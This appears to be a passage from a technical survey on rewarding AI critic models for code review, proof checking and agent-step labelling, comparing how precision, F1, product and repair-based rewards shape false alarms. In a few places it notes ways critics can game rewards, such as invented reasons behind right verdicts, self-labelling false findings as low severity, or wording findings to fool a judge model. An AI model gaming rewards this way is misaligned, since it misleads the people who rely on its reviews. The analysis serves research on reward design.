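The closest evidence on directly reducing false alarms comes from models that repair code. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which the reward depends only on whether the final program passes its unit tests, so unnecessary edits are not penalised if the program still works. This training raised the pass rate, but it also taught the models to edit more and to identify nonexistent bugs in correct code.

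Zhan and colleagues added a reward for small edits whose effect they could verify. In models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the average edit shrank from 7–15 lines to 3, while the pass rate stayed about the same. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max were given the trained 9-billion-parameter model's reasoning, the precision of their edits rose by 4.6 to 12.4 points without further training.

These are repair models, and the number of lines they edit is only a rough proxy for false alarms. The added reward also lets the model learn which lines needed changing, whereas a critic penalised for flagging sound work learns only that its flag was wrong.

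## Scoring a review that contains many findings

A code review can contain a dozen findings, some right and some wrong, so a single verdict is not enough to score it. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of language models as code reviewers, applies precision and recall to individual findings, where recall is the share of real problems that the review reports.

Longer reviews tend to have higher recall and lower precision. Suppose a critic has five possible findings, which are 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 10% likely to be real, and reports the likeliest ones first:

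| Findings reported | Real problems (average) | False alarms (average) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 55% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 46% |

A critic rewarded only for catching real problems maximizes its reward by reporting every finding it can generate, because an extra finding never reduces the number of real problems caught.

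Current code reviewers still face this trade-off between precision and recall. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares 12 configurations on a benchmark with 1,505 reference comments. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, found 23–29% of the reference problems (recall), but only 7–8% of its comments matched one (precision). These figures imply that it made roughly 4,000 to 6,000 comments. With Claude Opus 4.8, precision rose to 16% and recall fell to 13%. The paper's own reviewer had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%, which the paper attributes to a separate module that reflects on the findings. All the precision figures may be too low, because a comment about a real problem counts as wrong if the reference list omits that problem.

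### Learning the balance from human ratings

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was an early attempt to train a critic whose reviews contain several findings. McAleese and colleagues had no program that could score such a review, so they built the reward from human ratings.

Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find, although OpenAI did not enforce it strictly.

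Each contractor then compared four reviews of the altered code, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each review from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem. The last question was how good the review was overall.

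McAleese and colleagues trained a *reward model* to predict the overall rankings. They then used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO, to train the critic to write reviews that the reward model scored highly. They did not include an explicit penalty for false alarms. How much an invented bug reduced the reward depended on how much it lowered a contractor's overall rating, and the instructions called for reviews that were accurate, comprehensive and concise. A developer who wanted a different balance would have needed new ratings or a way to adjust the critic afterwards.

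Contractors often disagreed about which of two reviews was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of an inserted bug to check against. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. However, training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them.

Reinforcement learning made the critic more cautious. On code with bugs that people had found in ChatGPT's ordinary output, the trained critic was more precise than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues also attribute the gap to ChatGPT having received more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, the critic had higher precision and recall, so the training seems to have improved its judgment as well as making it more selective.

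Another test used answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem in one of these answers, contractors rechecked it with the critic's review in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. The other 76% may include real but minor problems as well as false alarms.

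### Choosing the length after training

To recover some of the lost comprehensiveness, McAleese and colleagues generated several reviews for each piece of code and selected one with a method called Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT writes each finding as a *highlight*, a quotation from the code, followed by a comment on it. The search makes the critic keep adding highlights:

1. It inserts the marker that opens a highlight, so that the critic has to quote some code and comment on it. The critic writes four versions of the review from this point.
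2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the end marker from each of these, along with any closing paragraph that has no highlight. It then opens another highlight, and the critic writes four continuations of each version.
4. The search again keeps the best two and repeats the process until it has completed four rounds.

The first round produces four reviews and the other three produce eight each, so there are 28 to choose from. The search selects the one with the highest value of:

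reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

The length modifier is the drop in reward-model score that the developer will accept for one more finding. Suppose the best reviews with two, three, four and five findings have reward-model scores of 1.5, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.4. With a modifier of 0, the search picks the review with two findings. It picks the review with three findings at 0.25 (1.3 + 3 × 0.25 = 2.05), four at 0.4, and five at 0.7.

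The modifier shifts the balance between missed problems and false alarms, as a flagging threshold does, but nobody can calculate it from how harmful each kind of error is, because reward-model scores have no natural unit. McAleese and colleagues instead chose four values that gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and used the four-highlight value as the standard setting.

The results for these settings formed a trade-off curve. As the modifier rose, the reviews became more comprehensive but contained more nitpicks and invented problems. Running the same search on ChatGPT also made its reviews more comprehensive, but ChatGPT did not reach high precision at any setting. The search could therefore adjust a critic's balance between comprehensiveness and precision, but it did not replace the training.

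This method lets a developer change the balance without retraining, but it requires generating 28 reviews for each one used. OpenAI's later reviewer for Codex lets users shift the balance through written instructions instead. McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on the curve was best for collecting training data. Finding out would have required collecting data and training separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

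### Rewarding coverage

If the developer has a list of the known problems, a program or another model can compare the review with it. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built such lists from real pull requests. A language model wrote its own version of each change, and the differences between that version and the code the project accepted became a checklist of points for a reviewer to raise. The critic's reward was based on how much of the checklist its review covered.

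Coverage is a form of recall, so this reward encourages long reviews. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward by a factor that stays at 1 up to a certain length and then falls. When they removed this factor from the training of a 7-billion-parameter critic, the coverage score barely changed (25.4 against 25.7 out of 100), but a measure of word overlap with the reference reviews fell from 11.5 to 3.3. They attribute this drop to extremely wordy reviews.

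A length limit is a poor substitute for a false-alarm penalty. An invented problem doesn't reduce the reward if the review stays under the limit, and in a longer review a real finding reduces it as much as an invented one of the same length. *Sphinx* also gives only 10% of the weight in its benchmark score to bug-free changes, where the right response is "No comment", so a critic that commented on every change could still score up to 90%.

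### Scoring every step of an agent's run

Rahman and colleagues designed a reward that depends on both kinds of error. Their critic, Scout, reads a record of an AI agent's work and labels every step correct or incorrect, so each step labelled incorrect is a finding. In their data, 45% of the runs contained a mistake, but only 9% of all steps were mistakes.

Scout is built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It first learned to imitate Gemini 3 Flash's explanations of the human labels. It then wrote its own analyses, and GRPO training rewarded those whose labels agreed with the human ones.

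The strictest reward is *exact match*, which gives 1 if every label is right and 0 otherwise. On long runs, it gives the critic almost nothing to learn from. If each label independently has a 90% chance of being right, only 4% of analyses of a 30-step run will be perfect. Rahman and colleagues sampled four analyses per run. At that rate, 84% of groups of four would contain no perfect analysis, and GRPO would learn nothing from those groups.

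*Average recall* gives partial credit by averaging the share of incorrect steps that the critic labels incorrect and the share of correct steps that it labels correct. On a run that contains mistakes, a critic that flags nothing scores 0 on the incorrect steps and 1 on the correct ones, for an average of 0.5. If it also earns 1 on each fully correct run, it will average 0.77 across the training data without finding any mistakes. Rahman and colleagues call this "over-flagging", although the critic is failing to flag.

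They chose to multiply the two shares instead. The *product* is 0 for a critic that flags nothing and also for one that flags everything. The table compares the three rewards on a 30-step run with three mistakes:

| Critic | Mistakes found | False alarms | Exact match | Average recall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 3 | 27 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
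| Critic A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Critic B | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Critic A finds two of the three mistakes and correctly passes 24 of the 27 correct steps, so its product is 2/3 × 24/27, or 0.59. Critic B finds all three mistakes but passes only 18 of the correct steps.

To reduce ties within groups, as described earlier, the full reward also gives credit for the overall verdict:

reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 if the critic is right about whether the run contains a mistake

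On a run with mistakes, the step score is the product. On a fully correct run, it is 1 if the critic flags nothing and 0 otherwise. A single false flag there loses the whole reward, because it reduces the step score to 0 and makes the overall verdict wrong, so more false flags on the same run add no further penalty.

False flags lower the reward only slightly on a run with mistakes. One more would lower critic A's product by 0.025 and its reward by 0.017. The first false flag on a correct run lowers the reward about sixty times as much.

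The best policy under this reward is to flag either nothing or a great deal, because the threshold for the first flag is much higher than for later ones. Critic A earns 0.71 when it flags a run that contains mistakes, and 1 when it flags nothing on a correct run, so it should start flagging only if it thinks the run is at least 58% likely to contain a mistake. After the first flag, it can no longer earn the reward for a correct run, so further flags matter only if the run contains mistakes. In that case, finding the third mistake would raise its product by 0.30 and a false alarm would lower it by 0.025, so another flag is worthwhile if it is more than 8% likely to be right.

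GRPO probably weakens this effect. It divides rewards by their spread within each group, so if four analyses of a run differ only in one flag, that flag gets the same weight whether it changes the reward by 0.30 or by 0.025. In such groups the threshold moves from 8% towards 50%. This may be one reason Scout did not learn to flag too much.

### How well Scout worked

Rahman and colleagues tested Scout on 258 runs held out of training. They report that it located the first mistake more often than much larger models did. None of those models located it in more than a third of TRAVERSE's software or computer-use runs. Scout also did well on scientific data analysis, which was not in its training data.

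They also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task:

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Scout's advantage on Terminal-Bench is large, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, Scout leads Gemini 3.0 Flash by three tasks out of 500.

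These results show that Scout can rank runs, but they don't show how many false alarms its analyses contain. Rahman and colleagues chose an attempt using Scout's estimate of the probability that the run was correct, and ignored the number of steps it flagged. They also report no version trained with a different reward, so it is unclear how much the product contributed to the results.

### Why F1 reverses the ranking

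F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is the usual alternative to the product. For a list of findings, it simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all real mistakes)

There are three real mistakes. Critic A raises five flags, two of them correct, so its F1 is 4/8, or 0.50. Critic B raises twelve flags, three of them correct, so its F1 is 6/15, or 0.40. F1 ranks A first, while the product ranks B first.

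The two measures compare false alarms with different totals. The product compares B's nine false alarms with the 27 correct steps, so B still gets credit for passing two thirds of those steps. F1 compares them with B's twelve flags, three quarters of which are wrong. If the run had 300 steps but the same errors and flags, the product would rise to 0.66 for A and 0.97 for B. Both F1 scores would stay the same, because F1 doesn't count the correct steps that a critic passes. The same number of false alarms therefore lowers the product less on longer runs.

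The reversal happens because F1 has a higher flagging threshold than the product. B raises seven more flags than A, and one of the seven (14%) is right. That is above the 8% threshold for improving A's product. If the number of real mistakes is fixed, another flag raises the expected F1 when its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For A, that threshold is 25%, so B's extra flags lower F1.

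Under the same rule, the threshold for reporting a finding is never above 50%, because F1 is never above 1. The threshold is lower for a weak critic. A developer who wants the critic to report only findings that are at least 80% likely to be real cannot get this from an F1 reward.

A variant called F-beta gives precision more weight when its parameter β is below 1. Its threshold is the critic's current score divided by 1 + β². With β = 0.5, the threshold is 80% for a perfect critic but only 40% for one that scores 0.5. The developer can instead fix the threshold at 80% by giving +1 for each real finding and −4 for each false one. Critic A would then score −10 and critic B −33, while a critic that flags nothing would score 0, so a weak critic may again learn to flag nothing.

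The choice also depends on how the findings are used. Extra flags do little harm if a quick automatic check follows, but they do more if someone relies on the first flag to find where a run went wrong. Suppose the first mistake is at step 7, and each critic's correct flags and false alarms are placed at random. Critic A's first flag then falls on the first mistake 30% of the time, compared with 6% for critic B, even though B finds every mistake.

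F1 and the product give a security hole and a typo the same weight. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* therefore also reports an F1 score in which a critical finding counts four times as much as a medium one, and a low-severity finding counts half as much as a medium one. If a program has one critical problem and four low-severity ones, a review that reports only the critical problem has an ordinary recall of 20% but a weighted recall of 67%. A developer who uses such weights in training should not let the critic set the weight of its own false alarms, because it could then label every doubtful finding "low" to reduce the penalty for mistakes.

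### What critics learn from an F1 reward

F1 has a low flagging threshold, yet critics trained with it have become more cautious. The previous section described how Su and colleagues saw this in a critic that marks unsupported passages in a text. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, found the same with a newer 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives precision and recall by the number of characters marked:

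| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 57.5% | 59.9% | 58.7% |
| Then GRPO with an F1 reward | 66.4% | 55.1% | 60.2% |
| Then GRPO with less weight on clean text | 62.2% | 58.7% | 60.4% |
| Then SOPO | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% |

Both research groups used the same reward, and the likely cause is again that a critic can earn a full score more easily on clean text than on text with a real fault. For example, if the unsupported phrase is 20 characters long and the critic marks the whole 100-character sentence containing it, the critic's F1 is only 0.33.

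Su and colleagues also tested this directly. They removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation and varied the reward for leaving clean text unmarked:

| Reward on clean text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.6% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 49.4% | 54.7% |
| 1.0 | 64.1% | 45.8% | 53.1% |

A larger reward for passing clean text made the critic more precise but lowered its recall, as expected from the arithmetic. (The paper's discussion states the opposite, but its figures show this result.) Most of the gain in precision came from raising the reward from 0.1 to 0.5. Raising it further to 1.0 added two points of precision but lowered recall by almost four. A developer who trains with F1 can therefore use this reward to control false alarms, provided the training algorithm does not cancel it.

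SOPO improved both precision and recall compared with GRPO by giving the critic more help during training. When the critic marks the wrong passages, a larger model often comments on its reasoning and asks a guiding question without revealing the answer, and the critic tries again. Extra attempts reduce the reward, so the critic gains most from being right the first time. After training, the critic works alone and makes one attempt. Dong and colleagues ran each trained critic on the test set ten times, and SOPO's average F1 was 3.9 points higher than GRPO's. They trained each critic only once, so part of this gap could be due to chance variation between training runs.

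## Rewarding findings that can be confirmed

A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a proof fails at step 7, and the critic rejects it because of an imaginary mistake at step 3. A reward for the verdict alone fully rewards this review, so training makes similar reviews more likely. A person who reads the review will look for a mistake that isn't there, and a model that revises the proof may rewrite a sound step and leave the mistake at step 7. Arbiter avoids this because it must supply a counterexample that a program can run, but a program can't run a proof written in ordinary language. For such proofs, a developer can have a second model check the reported problems, or have a model act on the review and see whether the proof improves.

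### Checking whether the reported problems exist

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a broadly sound proof with minor errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. The critic sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It lists the problems it found and predicts the score. Its first reward was:

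format × (1 − |predicted score − true score|)

The format term is 1 if the review contains the required parts and 0 otherwise. If a proof deserves 0, a prediction of 0.5 earns half the reward and a prediction of 1 earns none. Under this rule, the critic should withhold full marks when the proof is more than 50% likely to fall short of them, which is the same flagging threshold as for a plain right-or-wrong reward.

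This reward ignores the list of problems, so Shao and colleagues added *meta-verification*, a second model's check that the problems a critic reports exist and justify its score. Experts rated reviews written by the first critic, and reinforcement learning trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those ratings. A review gets 0 if all its reported problems are invented and 0.5 if some are. If they are all real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the problems. The critic's new reward is a product of three terms:

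format × (1 − |predicted score − true score|) × meta-verification rating

Suppose a proof shows that a sequence is bounded and concludes that it converges. Bounded sequences need not converge, and the rest of the proof depends on this step, so the true score is 0. The critic may find this gap. It may also claim that an earlier step divides by zero, although the proof has already ruled that out. For correctly formatted reviews, the rewards are:

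| Problems reported | Predicted score | Score term | Meta-verification rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The real gap and the invented problem | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The invented problem | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without meta-verification, the first three reviews would all earn 1. The last row shows why the score term is still necessary. The meta-verifier judges only the claims of error, so the rubric accepts any review that reports no problems, even if the proof is obviously wrong. Its rating is therefore closer to precision than to recall. A review that reports one real problem and misses four others can still get full marks if its score is right.

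On proofs held out from training, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that gave these ratings also supplied the training reward, so part of the rise may reflect the critic learning what that model rates highly. The critic could also have raised its rating by leaving out real problems it was less sure of, and Shao and colleagues don't report how many of the real problems its reviews included.

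In theory, meta-verification raises the confidence a critic needs before flagging work, as Arbiter's reward for counterexamples does. Suppose every proof is either sound or fatally flawed, and the critic reports one problem whenever it flags a proof. If the proof is flawed, this problem is real with probability *c*. A flag then earns *pc* on average, where *p* is the probability that the proof is flawed, and a pass earns 1 − *p*. Flagging earns more only when *p* is above 1/(1 + *c*), which is 56% when *c* is 80% and 80% when *c* is 25%. A critic that suspects a proof is flawed but can't identify the flaw will therefore often earn more by passing it.

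This critic was trained with GRPO, which weakens the effect but does not cancel it, because the effect comes from how often a flag earns a reward rather than from the reward's size. When flags are rare, the threshold under GRPO becomes 1/(1 + √*c*). If *c* is 25%, for example, the threshold is 67% instead of 80%.

Shao and colleagues then used the finished critic to help train a model to write proofs. When asked to review its own proofs, this model tended to rate them correct even when the critic easily found flaws. They therefore gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the model's review of it, which they scored with the same product. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 for explaining the flaw and nothing for calling the proof correct. With a lot of computation, the trained model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. No comparison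 shows how much meta-verification contributed to this score.

### Who checks the meta-verifier

The experts' ratings are the only outside check on the meta-verifier, as no third model reviews its work. Shao and colleagues argue that this is enough because confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one. The critic searches a whole proof without knowing what kind of mistake to look for, while the meta-verifier is told what the supposed mistake is and where. The meta-verifier doesn't have to solve the problem or decide whether the proof is correct, and under the rubric it should ignore any praise in the review. Shao and colleagues add that language models learn this task from fewer samples, but they give no figures.

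In the last two rounds of training, the two models labelled new proofs without human help, using several critic passes and several checks of each reported problem. The labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. But a proof gets a label of 1 if no pass finds a real problem, so a mistake that the critic consistently overlooks enters the training data as sound work. Meta-verification can't correct this because it examines only reported problems.

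Confirming a finding can also take more than checking its facts. *Veritas* (2026) describes an AI auditor that looks for defects in the programs that grade AI agents. The auditor reported 723 defects, and a further check rejected 565 of them. Only 4% of the rejections were for invented numbers or misread code, while 83% were because the program was working as intended or the auditor had exaggerated the severity. A meta-verifier that only checked whether the quoted code existed would have caught few of these false alarms.

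A developer can leave less to the meta-verifier's judgment by giving it the right answer. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives the meta-verifier experts' annotations of the errors in a proof and instructs it not to grade the proof again. A reported error counts only if it matches an annotated one and the text of the proof supports it. Problems the critic reports after the first fatal error don't count as false alarms. This method needs expert annotations for every training proof, and it could reject a real error that the experts missed.

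### Evidence that a simple rule can check

For some kinds of work, the critic can report a fault in a form that can be checked without a second model. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained critics to decide whether an image matches its prompt. If a prompt asks for a red cup and the image shows a blue one, the critic can explain the mismatch in words or draw a box around the cup.

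A small language model, Qwen3-4B, judged whether each written explanation meant the same as a reference explanation. A formula scored each box by its *intersection over union*, the area it shares with the reference box divided by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels too far to the right, the score is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67. A box around an entire image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would score only 0.01 against the same reference box.

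| Starting model | Accuracy before | Trained with explanations | Trained with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | 65.0% | 66.2% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.4% | 67.0% | 67.1% |

Verdicts were practically as accurate with explanations as with boxes, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that boxes are better. Boxes were clearly faster. Scoring one took 0.021 milliseconds, compared with 20.2 for an explanation, and each training step was about a fifth shorter. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a critic might word a bad finding so that a language model accepts it, which can't happen with a formula. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how often it happened with Qwen3-4B. Boxes also show only where a fault is, so a critic can draw a box around the right cup and still misidentify its fault.

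### Combining or separating the rewards

In the comparison above, the verdict and the evidence shared one reward. A right verdict earned 1 on a sound image and the score of its evidence on a flawed image, while a wrong verdict earned 0 (plus a format reward in every case). Zhang and colleagues point out that the critic learns to locate a fault only when it first gets the verdict right. They prove that the training signal for the evidence is at most the signal from rewarding evidence alone, multiplied by the critic's verdict accuracy. The signal is also noisier, because wrong verdicts remove it at random.

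Their alternative trains the two tasks separately. The critic sees every image, half of them without flaws, and is rewarded only for its verdict. It also sees a copy of each flawed image, for which it is rewarded only for the box marking the fault. Compared with the combined reward, this raised verdict accuracy from 66.1% to 66.8% for OmniVerifier-7B and from 67.1% to 68.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The gains were small and uneven. Both models did better at counting objects but worse at judging mazes, where Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 45.8% to 38.0%.

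The flagging threshold may also explain the difference. With the combined reward, a correct flag earns only its box's score, while a correct pass earns 1. If the average box scores 0.5, the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, by the same arithmetic as for proofs. Separating the rewards returns the threshold to 50%.

However, separating the rewards brings back the original problem. A right verdict earns full marks whatever evidence comes with it, and the location task contains no images without faults, so the critic never loses reward there for marking a fault that doesn't exist. The product in *DeepSeekMath-V2* directly penalises a right verdict with an invented reason. It seems the safer choice when people will read the findings, while separate rewards may suit a critic whose verdict is all that matters. Nobody has compared the two on written reviews of proofs or code.

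### Rewarding successful repairs

A finding can also be judged by whether it helps someone fix the work. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL this way. CTRL reads a program and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. Another model, the *reviser*, uses this feedback to rewrite the program. CTRL receives a reward of 1 if the new program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label the findings.

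The critic and the reviser both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters in the critic. Few critiques led to a successful repair at first. Xie and colleagues therefore had the model write critiques with the test results in view, and trained the critic to imitate them without seeing the results. GRPO training on 18,820 programming problems followed, with the reviser held fixed. On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, the results after one revision were:

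| Critic | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic or revision | – | – | 7.88% |
| Untrained model | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After imitation | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

The middle columns add up only if they are shares of all programs. At first, 7.88% of programs were correct, and on that reading the critic trained by imitation led the reviser to break 38% of those. Reinforcement learning cut this to 11% without an explicit penalty for false alarms. Its effect on verdicts was much smaller. Average F1 for passing and failing programs rose from 61.2% to 68.6% with imitation and to 69.1% with reinforcement learning.

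CTRL also helped a stronger reviser. GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the problems alone, 20.6% after five rounds of its own criticism, and 25.5% after five rounds with CTRL. Feedback helps less when most solutions are already correct. On MBPP+, a set of easier problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 77.8% at the first attempt and 78.7% with CTRL. After five rounds of criticism from GPT-4o, it solved only 74.6%, because the revisions fixed 4.3% of the programs and broke 7.6%.

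### How harmful false alarms affect the reward

In CTRL, a false alarm lowers the reward only if the reviser acts on it and breaks the program. Suppose that passing a program leaves it unchanged, that flagging a flawed program leads to a repair with probability *g*, and that flagging a sound one leads the reviser to break it with probability *d*. If the program is flawed with probability *p*, flagging improves the expected result by *pg* and harms it by (1 − *p*)*d*. The critic should therefore flag the program only when *p* exceeds *d*/(*g* + *d*), a threshold that depends on the reviser's abilities.

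Other researchers have given different rewards to the four possible outcomes. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three schemes: CTRL's reward for the final result, a reward for the change in correctness, and a reward mainly for repairs, which gives 1 for a repaired answer but only 0.2 for a right answer that stays right. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for a repair, −1 for damage and 0 for everything else, which is the same as rewarding the change in correctness. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a different value for each outcome.

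The last two columns give the flagging threshold for a weak reviser, which repairs 10% of flawed work and breaks 40% of sound work after a flag, and for a strong one, which repairs 50% and breaks 5%:

| Reward | Wrong to right | Stays wrong | Stays right | Right to wrong | Weak reviser | Strong reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 9% |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 80% | 9% |
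| Mainly repairs | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 44% | 2% |
| ReCrit's values | 1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −1 | 85% | 13% |

The first two schemes always have the same threshold, because they differ only in subtracting the original result, which the critic cannot influence. The scheme that mainly rewards repairs cuts the penalty for damage to a fifth, which encourages the critic to raise more flags.

Xi and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to criticise answers to school mathematics problems. With the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative, protecting right answers but not getting much better at having wrong ones fixed. With the reward mainly for repairs, it led the reviser to fix more wrong answers but put more right ones at risk. With all three rewards, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other.

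Their remedy was to reward accurate verdicts first. In a second stage, the critic earned 1 for a right final answer and 0.2 for a right verdict, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the critic from the first stage. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the results with Qwen2.5-3B were:

| Critic's training | Answers right after revision | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
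| CTRL's method | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Verdict stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages, but no verdict reward or KL penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages in full | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Rewarding verdict accuracy in either stage was enough to produce most of the gain in accuracy. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found that the same order, rewarding verdicts first and helpfulness later, worked better for critics of web pages than either reward alone or a mixture from the start. *RefCritic* (2025) also favours this order, partly because a verdict takes less work to score than a revision.

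ProCrit's critic, which reviews another model's judgment of whether a post is sarcastic, also combines both kinds of reward. It gives the judgment a quality score of 0, 1 or 2, and earns more for scoring correct judgments high and incorrect ones low. The repair reward is neutral when feedback brings no improvement, so the critic loses no repair reward for a false alarm that the other model ignores. But it still earns less for giving a correct judgment a low score.

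On the benchmark MMSD2.0, the full reward led to an F1 of 83.1% after revision. F1 fell to 82.6% without the repair reward, 82.2% without the reward for the quality score, and 82.4% without the format reward. These drops are similar, so they are weak evidence about which part matters most. On posts from another website, revision with the critic reduced F1 from 84.8% to 83.7%, because it found more of the sarcastic posts but also mislabelled more of the sincere ones.

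### Training the reviser to resist false alarms

ReCrit trains the model that receives criticism rather than the critic. The model answers a multiple-choice science question, gets a stock message that challenges the answer, supports it or asks the model to check it, and then answers again. The messages contain no information about the right answer, so the model has to use its own reasoning to decide whether to change its answer.

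Xu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to Qwen3.5-9B. The figures are averages over three benchmarks in chemistry, biology and earth science:

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| Reward based on the four outcomes | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.12% |
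| With adjusted values | 7.27% | 2.17% | 51.24% |
| With more weight on the second answer | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
| With a separate model choosing the final option | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

The reward for the final answer increased repairs and damage by almost the same amount. Separating the outcomes roughly doubled the repairs, and the adjusted values reduced the damage. The separate model in the last row brought more repairs but nearly tripled the damage, so the final system breaks more right answers than the untrained one. Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs from 3.48% to 5.09%, but at 0.4 repairs fell sharply and damage rose.

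These values may not work for a critic trained with GRPO. ReCrit samples several first answers to each question, so a group can contain both right and wrong starting points and all four outcomes. A critic's group normally concerns one piece of work, so only two of the outcomes are possible and the sizes of their rewards cancel out, as the size of a false-alarm penalty does. ReCrit's values then train the critic exactly as CTRL's 1 and 0 do.

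A better reviser also changes what the critic learns. If the reviser resists false alarms, *d* falls and the critic learns to flag at a lower threshold. The automatic repairs may still go well, but the critic becomes less suitable for people who have to read its flags.

### When a repair is poor evidence about the critique

A strong reviser can fix the work without help from the critic, or in spite of a bad critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this on writing tasks. Qwen3-8B revised the same first drafts with different feedback, and a benchmark scored the results out of 100:

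| Feedback | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| The critique of this draft | 2.78 |

About a third of the apparent benefit came from having a second attempt. The mismatched critiques were worse than no feedback, but the drafts still improved, so rewarding any improvement would often have rewarded these critiques. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) used a similar control for agents. In one comparison early in training, a new attempt raised the reward by 0.32 without a critic and by 2.82 with one.

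GRPO removes part of this problem because all critiques in a group concern the same work and go to the same reviser, so the group mean includes the benefit of a second attempt. But chance can still hide the difference between good and bad critiques. Suppose a reviser succeeds 85% of the time after a real finding and 80% after an invented one. If it makes one attempt with each, the invented finding earns at least as much reward as the real one in 83% of cases. A meta-verifier that judged both findings correctly would give the real one 1 and the invented one 0. A developer who relies on repairs can average several attempts per critique, but this multiplies the compute needed for training.

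The opposite error is to give no reward for a true finding because the reviser couldn't use it. If a reviser succeeds only 5% of the time even with a correct diagnosis, then in 66% of groups of eight critiques, every critique will earn 0 and the critic will learn nothing from the group. Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues tested models of different sizes with critiques based on test results. Critiques from a 32-billion-parameter model increased the number of problems solved by a reviser of the same size by 50%, but reduced it by 11% for a 7-billion-parameter reviser. Kim and colleagues found that a judge rated critiques from larger critics more highly, but that these critiques helped the same reviser only slightly more. Giving the same critiques to a larger reviser helped much more.

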